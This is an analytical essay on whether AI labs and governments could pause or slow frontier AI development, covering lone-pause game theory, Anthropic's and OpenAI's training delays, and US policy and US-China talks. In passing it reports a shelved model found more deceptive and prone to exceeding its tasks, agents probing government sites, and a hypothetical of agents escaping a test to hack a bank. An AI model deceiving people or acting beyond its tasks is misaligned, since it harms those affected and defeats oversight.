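How much reason they need depends on *d*. Let *p* be A's confidence that B will pause, and suppose that if B races, A also has probability *d* of noticing and then racing too. A's average payoff is 4*p* + 2*d*(1 − *p*) if it pauses and (5 − 3*d*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*) if it races.

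| Chance of catching a cheat | Average payoff from cheating on a pausing rival | Confidence A needs before pausing |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 4.0 | Certainty |
| 50% | 3.5 | 67% |
| 70% | 2.9 | 35% |
| 90% | 2.3 | 11% |

Better detection therefore makes it much less risky for a lab to pause first, which strengthens the case for one lab stopping and then resuming if nobody follows. A rival that never agreed to pause has little reason to hide that it is racing, so the lab would probably notice and lose only the time it had waited.

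The example also assumes Anthropic's conclusion, because it gives a company that pauses alone a 0. A company that thought two racers were far more dangerous than one might set that number at 3, and its best response to a racing rival would then be to pause. Real companies also face this choice repeatedly, against several rivals, and can reward or punish each other.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

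Anthropic used to have a policy of pausing even if its rivals did not. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each of which required certain security and safety measures. If Anthropic's models were about to reach a level whose measures weren't in place, it would have to pause training until the measures were ready.

The policy always had an exception for competition. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A 2024 revision said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

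In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It now lists what it will do by itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it moved many of the strictest safeguards to the industry list. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. According to Time, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

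Anthropic's main reason, which it repeated in June, was that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It also said that governments had been slow to act, that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that one company probably couldn't reach the highest levels of security without government help.

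Chris Painter of METR told Time that the change was understandable but worrying. Under the old policy, a new capability could trigger a halt in development. Painter feared that without such a trigger, danger could build up slowly without anyone ever feeling they had to stop. A simpler objection is that a promise to stop regardless of competitors matters most when competition is fierce, and Anthropic gave up the promise because competition was fierce.

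The reasons about testing and security are better than the one about rivals. A company can't keep a promise to stop at a threshold it can't measure. Anthropic chose to weaken its promise, but the same problem is just as much a reason to set a more cautious threshold.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI was the next company to slow down, again without an agreement. On 7 August it halted any work on its forthcoming Astra model that didn't meet stricter security controls, according to *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”* (2026) from the Chinese news agency 财联社. Tests had suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

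On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and rewards a model for doing tasks well. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, the largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and the results for Astra.

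OpenAI used part of the pause to build a monitoring system designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This cost continues after the pause ends, so it may eventually exceed the cost of the pause itself.

The pause is more impressive because OpenAI was behind Anthropic at the time. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) puts second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion for OpenAI and over $11.5 billion for Anthropic. In the two-player game, a company that is behind and under pressure from investors should keep racing. But OpenAI had just suffered a public disaster, and another could have done it more harm than a two-week pause. Some people online asked how outsiders could tell a safety pause from a training run that was going badly. Outsiders couldn't, which weakens any example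 such a pause might set.

In September OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI later said that stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable model had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Also in September, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal had found that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was given.

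Shelving a model protects customers from it, but its developer can still use it to build the next one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but the model had a lacklustre debut, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026), and OpenAI's annualised revenue has been flat since September. The report doesn't blame the pauses for this, and customers can be slow to spend more for many other reasons. If OpenAI did lose business by being careful, some of it probably went to Anthropic, which is far from the least cautious developer.

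### Six weeks or three days

Anthropic's six-week delay in November was different because no incident forced it. Amodei said the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before it began pretraining its next model. Ortutay reported that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Lotz (2026) explained in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company's experimental 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones applies only to models that advance the frontier.

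Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The group used a computer model of AI development in which AI systems increasingly speed up the research that produces better AI. The group compared when AI would reach certain abilities with the delay and without it. Because nobody knows the right assumptions, the group tried a wide range of them and reported the middle result.

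The six-week delay amounts to a slowdown of only a few days because Anthropic delayed a training run but kept doing research. Its staff and existing models can spend those weeks finding better methods, so the model that starts training in January should be better than the one that would have started in November. The chips meant for the November run can run experiments or improve other models instead. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected Anthropic might have been due to spend that time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

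The 14-day wait could matter more because it repeats. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a model from Lifland's group and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

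Gould and Bostock conclude that waits of this kind would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. Häggström reaches much the same view by imagining six more generations of Claude. Even if the wait for each one stopped all progress for 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

These estimates come from a model with very uncertain assumptions, so the difference between two days and five means little. But they would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for the November delay to gain even a month.

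Amodei could still be right that six weeks is substantial for the company. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning. On this measure, the models have improved about seven times as fast since early 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, a rival would make as much progress in six weeks as it would have made in about ten months at the old pace. Customers may also have to wait longer for the next Claude, even if Anthropic's research barely slows.

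The delay was also meant to improve security, and an estimate of when dangerous capabilities will arrive doesn't measure that. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop someone from stealing its next model, the delay could be worth far more than three days. The low estimate also weakens the warning that slowing down alone would backfire, because a delay that sets Anthropic's research back only a few days can't do much to help a reckless rival catch up.

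### Whether example moves rivals

Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on Anthropic's example influencing its rivals, and he called such effects "in fact very strong". If he is right, it is odd for Anthropic to argue that a lone pause would achieve little. The best reply is probably that rivals copy practices that require little sacrifice or help them hire people, and a long pause would do neither.

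Amodei also concedes in a footnote that a company that isn't in the lead can still influence others by setting an example, though less effectively. Mowshowitz argues from this that if Anthropic can influence the industry from second place, losing first place is a weaker reason not to slow down.

OpenAI's August pause may be the best evidence for Amodei's view. OpenAI paused partly because of its Preparedness Framework, which it introduced in late 2023, a few months after Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind followed with a similar framework in 2024. OpenAI might well have written its own rules anyway, since governments and safety groups were asking for them. But if Anthropic's policy encouraged OpenAI's, then even after Anthropic dropped its own promise to stop, its policy helped to stop a training run at OpenAI three years later.

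A clearer case of imitation came this autumn, when OpenAI's Pachocki published the data that Cotra and Denain analysed. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged that publishing it would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more important. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and added, "More than Anthropic did!" On 4 December, Kaplan released Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), "responding in kind".

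A lab gives up much less by publishing a chart than by stopping a training run. But Pachocki's proposal goes further than publishing. Each lab would separately adopt the same limits on how capable its models could become, without needing to wait for a treaty, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using this measure for limits, partly because it misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning.

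Public support for a slowdown has spread between companies faster than action. When Amodei called for one in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Hours after his November essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, asking for common safety standards so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind. *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (凤凰网科技, 2026) noted that it was less specific than Amodei's. The second essay was probably already being written when the first appeared, so the timing isn't good evidence that one caused the other.

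A fair test would be whether a rival copies a costly measure without an incident forcing it to. If OpenAI or Google adopted a wait like Anthropic's and let an outside evaluator confirm it, that would be strong evidence that one company's slowdown can influence others. Anthropic announced its wait less than a week ago, so it is too early to expect an answer.

### Whether Anthropic contradicted itself

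Read literally, the June essay is compatible with everything Anthropic has done since. Favaro and Clark wrote that a lone pause accomplishes much less than a joint one, so it could still accomplish something. They never promised that Anthropic would refuse to slow down alone. Putting off one stage of training while the rest of the research continues is also much less than the pause they had in mind.

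Anthropic was not entirely alone in slowing down in November, since OpenAI had already lost time to two pauses. Dearnaley thinks a company with Anthropic's goals should ideally move neither too fast nor slower than everyone else. A company following that rule would slow down when its main rival did. Anthropic did roughly that, though Amodei did not give it as a reason.

The delay is harder to reconcile with Kaplan's argument in February that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. Nine months later, Anthropic decided that its security and alignment weren't good enough for its next model and delayed training it while competitors kept working. The 2023 policy was written for almost exactly this situation.

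The new arrangement gives Anthropic more freedom than the 2023 policy, which would have forced the company to wait if the required safeguards weren't in place. Anthropic set the higher standard itself and will judge in January whether it has met that standard. Amodei says the company will wait longer if it hasn't.

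## Whether rival companies and governments would take part

Anthropic could delay its next model alone, but a joint pause would also need its American rivals, the leading Chinese developers and, in practice, both governments. Since June, many of these parties have said they would like the world to be able to slow AI down, but none has agreed to terms under which it would slow down.

### The employees' statement

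"Pacing the Frontier" is the broadest agreement so far among people who build frontier AI. More than 1,100 employees had signed it when it was released on 28 July, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask any company to slow down now.

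This is close to what Anthropic asked for in June, except that the employees wanted the US government to take the lead. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". He said they want the option of one, and a third party to support them if they ever need it.

IFP points out that the request could cover many different policies, and that under IFP's own version of pacing, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Signers could therefore have had different policies in mind, such as a treaty with China or a government research programme.

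The best-known signers include Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Amodei is the only one of the four who runs a company. Zhao's signature is good evidence that senior people at Meta are worried, but Zhao can't commit Meta to stopping.

### The other developers

Google has moved furthest toward taking part of the companies that have not slowed down. Within hours of Amodei's September call for a slowdown, the head of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it, and Google is working with OpenAI and Anthropic on a standards body.

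There is much less evidence of Meta's position. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Mark Zuckerberg joined other executives at the White House in September and spoke about building public confidence that the technology works as intended, which falls far short of accepting a limit on Meta's own training runs.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, welcomed Amodei's call in September. But he had also signed the 2023 letter shortly before starting xAI, so his support for a slowdown does not reliably predict what xAI would do.

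Only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly reported delaying training for safety reasons, and OpenAI's lobbying has not always matched its statements. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require. That may be true, but a pause would require the company to accept far more intrusive checks than the audits it has resisted.

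According to Goldstein, American companies appear to be ahead of the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. None of the three labs has given a prominent public answer to Anthropic's June offer. They have little reason to trust a company that is lobbying to restrict their access to chips, and they would presumably want Beijing's approval before promising to stop.

### The order that took two models offline

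The American government acted on frontier AI several times over the summer, but never to slow its development. On 2 June, two days before Anthropic's essay, President Trump signed an executive order that lets companies give the government up to 30 days to examine their most powerful models before release. Participation is voluntary, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the order a step in the right direction but wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases.

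Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the government did roughly that by other means. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had come out that Tuesday. It cited national security but did not specify the danger.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic complied by withdrawing both models from everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Press accounts of the effect differ but are compatible. Goldstein, writing a few days after the order, described a ban on foreign users. Nolan reported that Anthropic had suspended both models entirely for several weeks, while SiliconANGLE said it had pulled them "briefly". Fable 5 returned around 1 July, after a little under three weeks. Officials then held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which went first to partners the government had approved.

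These episodes suggest, in one respect, that a pause is possible. The government took a leading company's best models off the market in the middle of a race, without a new law, and the company obeyed. But the order restricted only who could use the models. Anthropic could keep training their successors, and a pause would have to stop that training.

The order may also have made companies less willing to let Washington run a pause. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called this use of export controls unprecedented and read it as an implicit threat to every frontier developer. It argued that a programme is voluntary "in name only" if the administration punishes companies that don't cooperate. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which makes the suspicion understandable but doesn't prove that the order was a punishment.

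Secrecy adds to the problem. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies in early August and presented a new voluntary framework. The government has not published the framework. Companies will stop together only if each believes that the same rules bind the others, which nobody can check without reading the rules.

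### The G7 meeting

Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also met the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, at their June summit in France and discussed common standards for advanced models. Altman's idea for an international forum came out of those talks. SiliconANGLE reports that analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wanted the G7 to accept the companies' help only if any agreement was enforceable.

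Even an enforceable G7 agreement would leave out China, which is not a member. Nor are Taiwan and the Netherlands, where the key chip companies TSMC and ASML are based. The G7 could set standards for American and European developers, but it couldn't bring about the joint pause that Anthropic described.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration objects to a pause because of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", Axios reported.

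Three weeks later, the administration got the companies to agree to something much milder. On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text with a second page of signatures. The signers were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord is therefore unrelated to the ban on superintelligence that campaigners proposed in 2025.

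Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up:

1. Internal controls would monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. Companies would also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
2. A team inside the company would check that these controls work.
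3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would check them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixed any problems.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signers acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and they agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices.

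None of the four layers limits how fast a company can go. A company could follow all of them and double its pace.

The outside auditor is the part of the accord most relevant to a pause. In November, Amodei wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps" to Anthropic's arrangement with embedded evaluators. This overstates the similarity, because Anthropic promised its evaluators access much like an employee's, while an auditor under the accord only has to judge whether the company's controls work. The auditor also reports to the company's own board, but in a pause the company's rivals would have the greatest need to know what an inspector found.

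The signers disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to take responsibility for safety. The accord's page of text settles so little that both can cite it.

It does show that all the leading American developers will sign the same document when a president asks them to. That has some value, because a pause would need such a document. Nvidia's signature could matter too, since any system for tracking chips would depend on its sales records. But the text required almost no sacrifice from the six, and they might not have signed one that demanded more.

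### China's position and the hotline

Bessent spoke as if China's refusal were a fact. The public evidence is thinner than that, and some of it points the other way.

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, but Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Although Xi's statement is a general principle that commits China to nothing, he sounded closer than Trump to Anthropic's June essay.

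At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers agreed on red lines for AI, including one that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, signed the agreement. That red line would rule out the third future in Anthropic's essay. But scientists in China can't make commitments for the government, just as Zhao can't make them for Meta, and the Fudan researchers who studied the June essay were more interested in Anthropic's business motives than in joining a pause.

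The summit's main result on AI was an agreement between the United States and China to set up a hotline for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced it on the evening of 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed it the next day in a one-page statement that gave little detail, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two countries also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, by the American account, they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

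A hotline could be very useful in an emergency. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Washington could use it to tell Beijing that this was an accident, not an attack. Beijing might not believe it, but without the hotline it would have to guess. The hotline also gives officials on both sides a reason to agree on what counts as an incident.

The hotline falls far short of a verified limit on AI development, which would also need an agreed cap, declared chips and data centres, inspections and a penalty for cheating. Each country decides what to report and can say nothing about a secret project.

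The Cold War gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps can take. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaties limiting nuclear missiles nine years later, in 1972. Anthropic thinks the world has less time than that. But today's governments have a working example to copy, which the superpowers lacked in 1963.

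Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability between the two countries last. That seems a fair description of the hotline, which is a way to manage the race without slowing it down. Amodei praised the hotline in a footnote on 30 November but mentioned no result from the dialogue planned for that month.

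### Building the option and using it

| Party | Support for building the option | Willingness to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for it in June | Expects to join a verified pause, and delayed one training run alone |
| OpenAI | Endorsed the employees' statement and wants an international body | Paused some training twice, and says it would slow down alone again |
| Google | Head of AI safety at DeepMind signed the statement | DeepMind's head backed a slowdown in September, but there is no public record of a pause |
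| Meta | Chief scientist signed the statement | No public commitment |
| xAI | Musk signed the White House accord, which doesn't mention pacing tools among its four layers | Musk welcomed Amodei's call, but there is no public record of a pause |
| Leading Chinese developers | No prominent public position | No prominent public position |
| US government | Agreed to a hotline and a dialogue with China | Bessent says the country can't pause |
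| Chinese government | Agreed to the same hotline and dialogue | Xi wants human control, but has offered no limit |

Support is much stronger in the middle column than in the last one, partly because funding research on verification doesn't delay anyone's next model. A company that opposes a pause can still want the tools, if only because a clumsy government might otherwise impose something worse. IFP makes a version of this argument when it warns that public alarm could lead to blanket bans on new data centres.

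The strongest reason to expect more is a shared fear of losing control of AI. In the two-player game from the discussion of lone slowdowns, each side gets 4 if both pause, and a side that races while the other pauses gets 5. Suppose racing also carries some chance of losing control of AI, which would leave everybody with nothing. If that chance exceeds 20%, racing against a paused rival is worth less than 4 on average, so neither side would want to cheat even if it could never be caught.

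The payoffs are invented, but the result helps explain why so much depends on how dangerous people think AI is. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity spans the threshold. Trump appears to think the risk is far lower, and if the estimated risk is low enough, racing becomes tempting again.

A government that is afraid still has a reason to race a rival that won't stop, which is the situation Bessent described. He objects to pausing without China, and his argument would be much weaker if China agreed to a pause that the United States could verify. Neither government has reported offering the other such a pause.

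AI companies' need for funding discourages them from pausing. Basu reports that on the day of the accord, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay that much expect better models. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thinks shareholders would make those decisions harder. A pause that bound every company would ease this pressure, because investors could not move their money to a faster rival. But a pause might also make investors doubt that AI companies are worth trillions of dollars.

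Export controls make China's participation less likely. IFP's plan, for example, has seven recommendations for extending the American lead, including tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and two for international cooperation. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States wants to win first and cooperate afterward.

Whether China would gain from a pause depends partly on whether chip production continues during it. Chinese models are perhaps six to twelve months behind American ones, and Goldstein attributes the American lead mainly to computing power, which China is determined to match. If both countries could keep making chips, China could use the pause to close the gap in computing power, which would give Beijing a reason to join and Washington a reason to refuse. If the pause also froze chip production, it would preserve the American advantage, and these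 incentives would be reversed. A compromise could, for example, let China build up to an agreed level, but that would mean relaxing the export controls that Anthropic and IFP want to tighten.

Goldstein thinks China has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American lead. He offers no evidence for this motive, and it may not matter much. Countries often sign arms agreements to hold a rival back, and if inspectors can check that both sides comply, each gets the limit it wanted on the other. Without inspections, Goldstein's suspicion would be a good reason to stay out of an agreement.

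IFP wants American officials to use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI ability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Neither government would have to agree to a pause first. If China refused even to discuss such guidelines, Bessent's claim would have much better support than it has now.
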